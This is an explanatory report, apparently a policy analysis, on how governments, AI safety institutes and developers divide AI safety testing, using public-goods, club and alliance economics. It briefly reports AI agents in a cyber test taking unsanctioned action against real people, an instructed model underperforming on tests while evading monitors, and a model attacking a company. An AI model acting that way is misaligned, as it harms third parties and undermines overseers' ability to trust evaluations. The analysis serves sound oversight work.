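# Dividing responsibility for shared AI safety testing between multilateral coalitions and bilateral deals

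## What is there to divide in shared AI safety testing?

AI safety testing examines what harm an advanced AI model could do and how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that build these models, test them in-house. Since 2023, a growing number of governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. These institutes share the work with developers and with each other, either among many states or between two parties.

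A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its release. It covers the model's capabilities and its safeguards, which are the measures that keep users from accessing dangerous capabilities and keep the model following its instructions.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from the US company OpenAI, is a useful example because so many parties helped test it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's own risk rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal.

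OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its tightened security rules, but kept testing the model. For one test, it gathered 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and had Astra try to turn them into working attacks. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

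Companies with products to sell carry out nearly every step in that account, which is the most obvious reason governments want their own tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that an outside tester can check a developer's claims without a conflict of interest, and that a state tester can also bring in national security expertise that companies lack. Repeated tests also give ministers some warning of what is coming. CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on the companies' own word, which bears on how states share the work.

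### Six jobs

A safety test involves at least six separate jobs: granting access to the model, designing the test, running it, interpreting the result, acting on it and warning others. The best-documented case is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to measure hacking ability. AISI published its results for Astra on 1 December 2026, three months after the release, but the jobs are the same when testing happens before a release.

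The developer decides how much access testers get to a closed model like Astra, because the model runs only on computers the developer controls. AISI asks for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. Testers keep the safeguards on to learn whether they work, and switch them off to learn what would happen if they failed. Zero Energy ran with them off. A developer close to a launch may not want to wait for the tests, since AISI allows one to two weeks for automated ones, including the report, and several weeks for thorough work by human experts. Nobody has to grant access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the US government's testing centre could assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese one, without asking its developer.

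Much of the effort goes into design. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, a US security company, assisted, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, helped review the network's security. The model had to gain administrator control over the fictional company's research systems, and the designers had not planted a route for it to find. Designers of such tests usually start from a path to real harm and work back to the skills a model would need. This can require secret knowledge about attackers, so not every partner can take part.

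Running the finished test takes little time and money by comparison. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each time Astra solved the network, and 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those dollar figures exclude staff, but the gap between five months and two days is still a good reason for one institute to borrow another's test. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations. Running a test can also be dangerous, so whoever runs it has to contain the model. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

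Somebody then has to interpret the result, and two careful institutes could disagree about how worrying the same logs are. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But the network had no human defenders, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, because better tools, a larger computing budget or a human guide could all have taken them further.

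The developer is mostly responsible for acting on the result. It can delay a model, strengthen its safeguards, restrict who may use it, or release it regardless. CEPA reports that before GPT-5 was released in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users make biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the launch. Governments can also act by changing the law or securing their own networks.

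Warning is a separate job because the people who need the warning often had no part in the test. After Zero Energy, the NCSC warned British organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told them to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they could not monitor. He also cautioned them against treating the test as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI had a smaller group to warn about the two previously unknown flaws in V8, the people who maintain the software.

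### Who takes part, and who can insist

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was CAISI during most of the events covered here. The centre is AISI's closest testing partner and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.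 It is also instructed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which makes it an advocate for the industry that both bodies test.

Besides the United Kingdom and the United States, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has eight members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the Network's launch.

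Independent evaluators are private organisations, including charities and companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested pre-release versions of Astra for biological risks and that the security firm Irregular tested its hacking ability. In late 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four more evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code and training data where their work requires it, which goes beyond anything on AISI's 2024 list.

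None of these evaluators can demand a model, and neither can AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to compel access, and that only legislation could give it that power. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had twice within a month declined to submit a model to AISI. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, but it has the advantage of belonging to the government whose laws apply to the leading American developers. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to put AISI's access in doubt.

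The European Union has gone further with a binding law, the AI Act. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, with fines for refusal. These powers may not produce better tests. A regulator can force a developer to provide a connection to its model, but much of what AISI asks for is candid conversation with engineers, which is hard to compel. Goodwill may well produce richer access while it lasts, but a third party can end it.

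### Doing a task and answering for a release

Any of the six jobs can go to a party that does it well, but the decision to release a model is separate from them. SecureBio is responsible for the quality of its biological tests, and AISI for the soundness of Zero Energy and for keeping the models inside it. OpenAI alone decided to release Astra and is accountable for what follows. In late 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in dozens of incidents.

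The institutes have been careful to leave deployment decisions to developers. The UK government describes AISI's findings as a help to companies in making those decisions, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) AISI says it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. Any burden-sharing scheme can therefore divide the testing of a model among institutes, but not the decision to deploy it, because no institute makes that decision. A government is still responsible for its own conduct, for instance if it sees an alarming result and tells nobody.

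Institutes also do not certify models as safe. In 2024 AISI judged the science "too nascent" for that. Part of the difficulty is that a model that breaks into a network has shown it can, but a failed attempt does not prove that it can't, because the tester may not have found the right prompt or tools. In experiments where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could also deliberately underperform on a test without detection. The experiments don't show whether it would do so without the instruction, but a low score from a model with that ability is weaker evidence than it used to be.

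*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that institutes might come to resemble the US agency that crash-tests cars and rates them with up to five stars. But unlike a crash-tested car, a model can develop different abilities after release, because users can give it new tools or train it further. The same caution applies to mutual recognition, which *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed for the Network. Under such an agreement, a state accepts a partner's test results instead of repeating the test, but for now those results measure only one version of a model under stated conditions.

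### Coalitions and bilateral deals

A coalition, such as the Network, is an arrangement among three or more states on common terms. A bilateral deal is an arrangement between two parties, which need not both be states. AISI has deals with Germany and with Microsoft, and two developers could also make one. Either form can produce a joint test, which two or more bodies design, run or interpret together. Bilateral deals came first. CSIS noted that Britain already had partnerships with the United States, Canada and France when the Network first met.

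- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it and the United States launch their institutes.
- April 2024: AISI and its US counterpart agree to test models jointly.
- May 2024: The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launches the Network at a summit in Seoul.
- 19 November 2024: The British and American institutes publish a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
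- 21 November 2024: The Network's members begin their first meeting, in San Francisco.
- December 2024: The same two institutes publish a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1.
- February 2025: AISI replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes CAISI.
- May 2026: AISI announces agreements with Microsoft and with Australia's institute.
- June 2026: Britain and Germany issue a joint statement on AI safety and security.
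- July 2026: The Network completes its first guidance for outside evaluators.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports that the White House has asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies have reviewed them.
- 11 October 2026: The White House has reversed course, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.
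- 1 December 2026: AISI reports that two Astra models have solved Zero Energy.

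## Why do a few states pay for testing that many use?

AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI fixed them before the launch. British taxpayers paid for the testers, but an attack could have harmed people in any country, so Britain could not have kept the benefit of the fixes to itself.

Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. One party can use it without leaving less for others, and the provider has no practical way to stop anyone from using it. A state that benefits from a public good while paying less than its share is free-riding.

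The modern theory of public goods starts with the American economist Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), which was two and a half pages long (Pickhardt 2006, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Samuelson later traced its ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. His theory concerned goods that many people can use at once. The economist Richard Musgrave was largely responsible for later adding to the textbook definition that it is difficult to keep people from using these goods.

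Samuelson wanted to know how much of such a good a society should buy. If only one person can use a thing, it is worth making when that person values it above its cost. But everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. A group should therefore keep buying until the value of one more unit to all its members together has fallen to the cost of that unit:

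v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c

Here v₁ is what one more unit is worth to member 1, and c is what the unit costs. A member that pays the full cost and ignores what the unit is worth to the others stops buying much earlier, when its own v has fallen to c, so the group ends up with too few units.

Mancur Olson, another American economist, applied this to organisations in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is so small that usually nobody buys any of the good voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, one member may care enough to pay for some of the good, though still less than would be best for the group, and the members who care most pay more than their share. The Network, with ten members, is a small group in this sense.

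### Two evaluations and three states

Suppose states A, B and C could all use the results of a cyber evaluation that costs 10. The results are worth 12 to A, 6 to B and 3 to C. A pays for the evaluation alone because it still gains 2, while B and C gain 6 and 3 without paying. A bears the whole cost and gets 57% of the total benefit.

A could ask the others to contribute, but it has little leverage. It can only threaten to cancel the evaluation, which would leave A worse off by 2.

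Now take an evaluation of how well a model can persuade people. It also costs 10, but it is worth only 8 to A, 4 to B and 2 to C. Nobody funds it alone, so it doesn't happen, even though it is worth 14 to the three of them together. If they split the cost in proportion to what each gets out of it, all three are better off:

| State | Value of the persuasion evaluation | Share of the cost | Gain after paying |
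|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 4 |

Reaching that agreement is harder than it looks from the table. C knows that A and B together value the evaluation at 12, which is enough to cover the cost without C. If they go ahead without it, C gains 2 instead of 0.6. B is less able to try this, because A and C together value the evaluation at exactly 10, its full cost, and would gain nothing by paying for it. Each state also has a reason to understate its interest, since that would lower its bill. And real governments can't put a figure on what an evaluation is worth to them until they have seen the result, and perhaps not even then.

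### What Olson and Zeckhauser measured in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, extended the theory from individuals to states, using NATO as their main case. Most of NATO's European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that national interest could explain this difference, which some people blamed on a lack of responsibility among the allies.

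They illustrated the mechanism with two invented allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. A unit of defence costs both the same, but Big Atlantis values it more. Once allied, each benefits from the other's forces. If both kept buying what they had bought before, they would have more defence than either would choose to pay for, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to the amount it bought alone. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

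The outcome is less extreme in practice, because free protection from an ally works like extra income, and a state may spend part of that income on more defence. But the larger state still provides more than its proportional share. Suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same incomes and tastes per head, and provides twice as much defence. One more unit of defence costs both countries the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people. So either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less.

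In this theory, a "large" ally is one that places a high total value on the good. High income is one reason a state might do so, but a state on the enemy's border may value defence more than a richer state far away.

Large allies are in a weak bargaining position too. Once they have signed a treaty, they can no longer threaten to leave a small partner undefended, and withholding their own forces would hurt them more than it would hurt the partner. A has the same problem with the cyber evaluation.

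Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory with rank correlations, which compare two orderings of the same countries and range from 1 when the orderings match to −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| What they compared | Countries and year | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National product and the share of it spent on defence | 14 NATO members, 1964 | 0.490 | Yes, at 5% |
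| National product and UN contributions relative to the normal assessment | 97 UN members, 1961 | 0.404 | Yes, at 1% |
| National income and the share of it spent on foreign aid | Aid donors, 1960 | 0.770 | Yes, at 1% |
| National product and the share of it spent on foreign aid | 12 aid donors, 1962 | 0.439 | Not quite, at 5% |
| National income and the share of it spent on NATO infrastructure | 14 NATO members, 1960 | −0.538 | Yes, at 5% |

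In 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The correlation was far from perfect. Germany, the second-largest economy, ranked only sixth in the share it spent, and Portugal, the second-smallest, ranked second with 7.7%. But the correlation held when Olson and Zeckhauser controlled for income per head, so they could rule out the explanation that richer populations buy more defence.

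The infrastructure figure is the most useful one for designing a testing coalition. NATO members paid for their main forces separately but shared the cost of pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so each member paid only a fraction of the cost of an additional pipeline. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States had 63% of the members' combined income in 1960 and about 74% of their military budgets, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. The smaller allies had other reasons to pay, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the countries they stood in. The figures therefore don't prove that cost-sharing alone lowered the US share.

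Those host countries got something their allies couldn't use, which Olson and Zeckhauser called a non-collective benefit. Portugal got one from its main forces too, because troops it raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola also counted towards NATO's strength. The more a state gets for itself out of its contribution, the less tempted it is to leave the work to others. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, oddly, that some mistrust among allies can be good for an alliance, since members that don't fully rely on one another keep larger forces.

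### How well the result has held up

Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer thought the theory was plausible but the evidence for it was poor. A large country may spend more on defence because it has more to do with its armed forces. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) contrasts Denmark, whose interests hardly extend beyond the North Atlantic and north-west Europe, with the United States, which has troops in 150 countries. The gap between their defence budgets would exist even if Denmark never free-rode on its allies.

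They therefore looked at growth in military spending from 1956 to 1988 instead of its level. For each smaller NATO ally, they estimated how strongly its spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending beyond the American rate. If the two responses added up to less than one, they counted the ally as a free rider.

Most of the smaller allies were free-riders by this measure, but the smallest free-rode no more than the medium-sized ones. Geography mattered more than size. Excluding Portugal as an outlier, allies free-rode less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or faced one across a narrow sea, and more the farther their capitals were from Moscow. The measure is strict, though, because American spending also rose for the war in Vietnam, and an ally that didn't keep up would look like a free-rider even if that war did nothing for its security.

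Other researchers have also struggled to confirm the claim about size. A study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which PoliSciData summarises in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economy free-ride. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding* describes the results of tests based on defence budgets as mixed. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, objects to the term itself. He argues that if European allies appear to free-ride, it is because they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a Cold War bargain with the United States. If so, defence budgets leave out part of what they gave in return for protection.

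The theory explains well why a group tends to provide too little of a public good, and there is decent evidence that many states rely on a powerful partner. There is much less support for the idea that ranking members by size shows who is free-riding. For the same reasons, a testing institute's small budget is weak evidence of free-riding.

### Best shots and weakest links

Olson and Zeckhauser also assumed that contributions add up, so that a Danish battalion strengthens NATO as much as an American one does. Contributions to testing often don't add up this way. If ten institutes each built a poor copy of Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, the ten copies together would not be as good as the original.

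The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that individual efforts can combine in ways other than adding up. With a best-shot good, everyone benefits from the best single effort, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it. With a weakest-link good, the poorest effort sets the level for everyone, as when each village maintains its own stretch of a sea wall. If three institutes put in efforts of 5, 2 and 1, the group gets 8 if efforts add up, 5 from a best-shot good and 1 from a weakest-link good. If the weakest institute doubles its effort to 2, the sum rises to 9 and the weakest-link result to 2, but the best-shot result stays at 5.

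These differences change how tempting it is to free-ride. In the best-shot case, the two weaker institutes may as well do nothing, because their work adds nothing to the total. In the weakest-link case, an institute that slacks lowers the level for itself too, and can't rely on the others to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people take turns contributing. As they expected, free-riding was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link ones.

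Most real cases, including most testing jobs, lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes and Hartley 2007) describes "better-shot" goods, where strong efforts count for more than weak ones but the weak ones still count, and "weaker-link" goods, where the reverse is true.

Designing a test comes closest to a best-shot good. A partner that could borrow the Zero Energy network, as it can already borrow AISI's Inspect software, would gain little by spending months building its own. The term fits less well when a design depends on secret knowledge about attackers, which its owner may not be able to share, or when partners worry about different harms. Kenya, for example, may learn little from an English test of a model's safeguards about how well they work in Swahili.

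Running a test is a best-shot job only if the model succeeds at the task, because one success settles the question for everyone. If the model fails, another institute with different methods has a real chance of finding what the first one missed. Efforts then add up, at least as long as the institutes don't all make the same mistakes. A coalition that hands each test to a single institute will therefore save money but have less reason to trust reassuring results. A second opinion is also useful for interpreting results, because it is independent.

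Keeping tests secret and AI agents contained is the clearest weakest-link job. If ten institutes hold the same confidential test, whether it leaks depends on the one with the worst security, and a model trained on the leaked questions could then get a misleading score. An AI agent that escapes from one institute's test can also attack people in any country. The incident in AISI's cyber test shows that even a well-funded, experienced institute can be the weak link.

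Access doesn't fit any of these types, because the developer grants it and the institutes can't produce more of it by working harder. One institute with deep access could serve all the others, but only to the extent that the developer lets it share what it learns.

A developer that acts on test results by repairing its own model's safeguards protects people everywhere, so a single effort is enough for that model. Across developers, protection depends more on the model with the weakest safeguards, since someone planning an attack can choose that one. This only applies to models capable enough to be dangerous, so a weak model with no safeguards may not matter much.

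Warning others combines both types. One institute is enough to discover a flaw, but each country has to pass the warning on and act on it. For example, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A country that ignored such a warning would mainly harm itself, so warnings fit the weakest-link type poorly, except where attackers could use that country's computers to reach others.

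A coalition that wants better tests should put much of its money into one or two strong test designers, even if this looks unfair. If it wants better security, it should spend on the member with the weakest security, because asking that member to contribute more could make security worse.

### What the budgets show

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI, its American counterpart, received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

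Journalists disagree about the size of the gap. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, or 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million, which is closer to the Associated Press figure. Both budgets cover more than testing, and AISI's includes research on making AI safer. CAISI's $10 million also leaves out whatever American security agencies spend on classified tests.

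The British and American governments may both soon spend more. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and reports that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the 2026 Budget added £120 million. Neither that article nor The Straits Times says what period the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. In the United States, a bill before Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would need about $100 million. He had proposed an amendment for that amount and then withdrawn it.

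If national income determined who pays, as in the simplest version of the NATO test, the United States should spend the most. Its economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, yet Britain spends six to eight times as much on its institute as the United States does. Relative to income, that is about 50 to 65 times as much. Two countries are too few to show a correlation, and repeating the 1966 test properly would require the budgets of all ten Network members, calculated the same way. But differences in wealth clearly can't explain the gap between the two biggest partners in testing, though they may well explain why Kenya doesn't run an institute the size of Britain's.

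The presence of developers doesn't explain the spending in any simple way either, because most of the leading ones are American. Hosting them may even reduce spending, since the US government has other ways to influence companies under its own laws. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the US developer Anthropic, and Transformer reports that CAISI's technical findings seem to have had little effect on that decision. Britain has no comparable power over American companies. A well-staffed institute that developers find useful is one of the few things it can offer them in return for access, so part of the £66 million can be seen as spending to secure it.

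Britain also gets considerable benefits from AISI that other countries don't. AISI's chief technology officer is the prime minister's AI adviser, and Britain's cyber defence authority used the Zero Energy results to warn British organisations. The government announced the £120 million as part of a wider security package, which also included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain needed the means to "protect its people and shape its own future". These are non-collective benefits, like those that kept some NATO budgets up. In the three-state example, Britain would be like A if the persuasion evaluation also gave A's security services information worth 3. A would then value the evaluation at 11 and pay for it alone.

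How Britain uses the results of testing is better evidence that it values testing highly than how much it spends, because we can observe the uses separately from the spending. If we inferred the value from the spending, using it to explain the spending would be circular. But Americans also have plenty to lose from cyberattacks and biological weapons, so national benefit can't explain why CAISI's budget is so small.

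Politics explains some of that. The White House removed a new CAISI director after four days in April 2026, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials. But funding was already low under President Biden, when the centre received only $10 million in fiscal 2024. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the hearing where Obernolte spoke that CAISI could use more money and that experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

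The United States benefits from British testing, but this seems to be the result of neglect rather than a plan to let Britain pay. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. An American budget that stays flat while Britain spends heavily would also count as free-riding by Plümper and Neumayer's measure. But free-riding ordinarily means holding back because somebody else will pay, and there is little sign of that motive. Obernolte argued for more money because of a new threat, OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. And in September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, which it would hardly have done if it were happy to rely on British tests.

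The charge of free-riding is stronger against states that use Britain's published results and free software without paying for much testing of their own. Even so, it may be sensible for them not to duplicate testing that is a best-shot good. They would have to show that they contribute elsewhere, for instance by keeping shared tests secure or covering languages that AISI doesn't.

Olson and Zeckhauser recommended changing who pays for each additional unit rather than lecturing small allies about fairness, which they thought was pointless. AI safety has a modest example of pooled funding in AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as intended. Its supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's government, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard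 AI development*. Such research is easier to pool than testing because it doesn't require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Pooled funding also differs from the arrangement that worked for NATO's pipelines, under which every ally agreed in advance to pay a fixed percentage of whatever the group decided to build.

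## When does a pair do better than a large group?

Adding states to a testing group lowers the cost for each, but every extra state could also leak what the group shares. A repaired safeguard protects people everywhere, but institutes can keep unpublished results, test questions, and the details of unfixed software flaws to themselves. Economists call these club goods because members share them and can exclude outsiders.

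### The right size for a club

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, set out to explain how many people should share such a good. Samuelson had divided goods into purely private and purely public ones. James Buchanan, another American economist, thought that few goods were purely public, and he used a swimming pool as his example of something in between. A pool may cost more than it is worth to any one person, so nobody buys one alone. If several people share it, each new member lowers the others' dues but also makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting people until:

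what one more member saves the others = what the extra crowding costs them

The best number of users for a pair of shoes is one. A purely public good has no upper limit on users, because a new member takes nothing away from the others and can help to pay. The best number of members for a swimming pool depends on its size, since a larger pool holds more people before it feels crowded. It also depends on wealth. Buchanan noted that middle- and low-income communities organise shared pools, while people in rich communities have private ones.

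Clubs also make it easier to collect money, because a state that understates how much it values a test could lose its place. According to *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of the idea, Buchanan invented clubs as a way for each person to pay exactly what he wanted for a shared good.

A tenth institute can read a test report without getting in the way of the other nine, but a larger group still has drawbacks. Much of the problem is the risk of a leak. A developer's engineers may also have to answer ten sets of questions, and ten governments may need longer to agree on a report than the developer is willing to wait.

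Buchanan explicitly limited his theory to people who join a club for the good it provides, leaving out those who join for the company. A government that joins a testing coalition mainly for diplomatic standing might therefore stay long after the testing has stopped being worthwhile for it.

### What a leak does to the best size

Suppose that several institutes share a confidential test, and that each has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each member, so for n members:

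chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

Suppose also that testing is worth 10 with two members and 16 with ten. The net value is this worth minus the chance of a leak times the harm a leak would cause.

| Members | Value of testing | Chance of a leak | Net value if a leak costs 100 | Net value if a leak costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.0% | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 18.3% | −2.3 | 12.3 |

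The pair does better if the harm from a leak is set at 100, and the larger group does better if it is set at 20. They break even at about 42. The same ten states could therefore sensibly share one test among all of them and leave another to two. If the questions of a general-knowledge test leak, somebody has to write new ones, but criminals can use a leaked attack on unpatched software the same day.

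A pair that does better than a group of ten may still be too small, because the best size may lie between the two. Suppose the third member adds 2.0 to the value of testing, and the members after it add 1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which takes the total from 10 to 16. If a leak would cause a loss of 100, the third member adds 1.9 to the expected loss, so admitting it is just worthwhile. The fourth adds almost as much expected loss but only 1.3 in value, so the group should stop at three. If a leak would cause a loss of 20, the group should stop at seven, with a net value of 12.7.

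Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten institutes kept the test with the same cloud company, and that company were the only source of risk, one breach would expose every copy. The chance of a leak would be 2% however many members there were. The group of ten would then do better than the pair, by 14 to 8, even with a leak counted as a loss of 100. If there were instead a 1% chance of a shared breach and a further 1% chance for each member separately, the chance of a leak would be 3.0% for the pair and 10.5% for the ten. The pair would again do better, but only by 7.0 to 5.5.

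A shared weakness favours the larger group because a second leak of the same file does little further harm, so the group is better off if its members' failures coincide. But a store that holds ten governments' secrets is a more attractive target. If that raised the chance of a breach from 2% to 10%, the net value for ten members would fall from 14 to 6, no better than for two institutes that store their copies separately.

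Members also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose nine institutes each have a 1% chance of leaking and a tenth has an 11% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is 18.7%, about the same as before. Without the riskiest member, it falls to 8.6%. If that member adds only 0.2 to the value of testing and a leak reduces the value by 100, leaving it out would raise the group's net value from −2.7 to 7.2. A pair of the safer institutes would do slightly better, at 8.0, and four of them would do best, at 9.4. Leaving out the riskiest member is harder when the others can't replace it, for example because only it tests models in certain languages. The group could then give it work that doesn't require the secret material.

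A pair can also assign blame more easily. If a file leaks and one institute knows that it wasn't the source, it has one suspect in a pair, or two if the developer also had a copy, and at least nine in a group of ten. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that when states deal with each other repeatedly, how likely they are to cooperate depends partly on how well they can tell a partner that cooperates from one that defects. An institute that expects to escape blame has less reason to spend money on security, so the 2% might go up as the group grows. The group can reduce this risk by giving each member a slightly different copy of the test, which would at least identify the source of a leak.

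None of these probabilities was measured, and a real institute would struggle to estimate its own chance of leaking, let alone a partner's. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing which facts would change the answer.

### Forty-five deals or nine

A drawback of working in pairs is that a state needs a separate deal with each partner. If ten states all make bilateral deals with one another, each state signs nine, for a total of 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2, because each deal has two signatories). An eleventh state would have to negotiate ten more. A coalition needs only one agreement, but all ten members have to accept its wording.

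A cheaper arrangement makes one state the hub. Each of the other nine, the spokes, signs a deal only with the hub. That takes nine deals, and an eleventh state adds only one. But if the two sides of each deal split the cost of negotiating it equally, the hub pays half of the total and each spoke pays an eighteenth.

In return the hub gains bargaining power. Suppose each of the ten states produces test results worth 1 to every other state, and the hub passes everything on, so each spoke receives results worth 9. A spoke that falls out with the hub loses all 9, while the hub loses only that spoke's results, worth 1. If every pair of states had its own deal, 45 in all, two states that fell out would each lose 1. The hub can use this difference to ask for a fee, to insist on its own testing methods, or to see results before anyone else. It also sees everything the spokes share with each other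 and can choose what to hold back.

The nine spokes could leave together and make one of themselves the new hub. Each would lose only the old hub's results, worth 1, while the old hub would lose 9. So the hub is strongest when its own results are much better than anyone else's, or when the spokes don't trust each other enough to leave as a group. A few direct deals between spokes would also weaken the hub.

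Secrecy limits what a hub can do for its partners. Governments often share sensitive information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on. If all nine spokes insist on that, the hub's nine deals don't let them learn from one another, and they would need the other 36 deals to do so.

AISI is probably the closest thing to a hub among the testing institutes because it has many bilateral partnerships. But most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, so it depends on those companies for model access, which is what its partners value most.

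### Agreements that nobody can enforce

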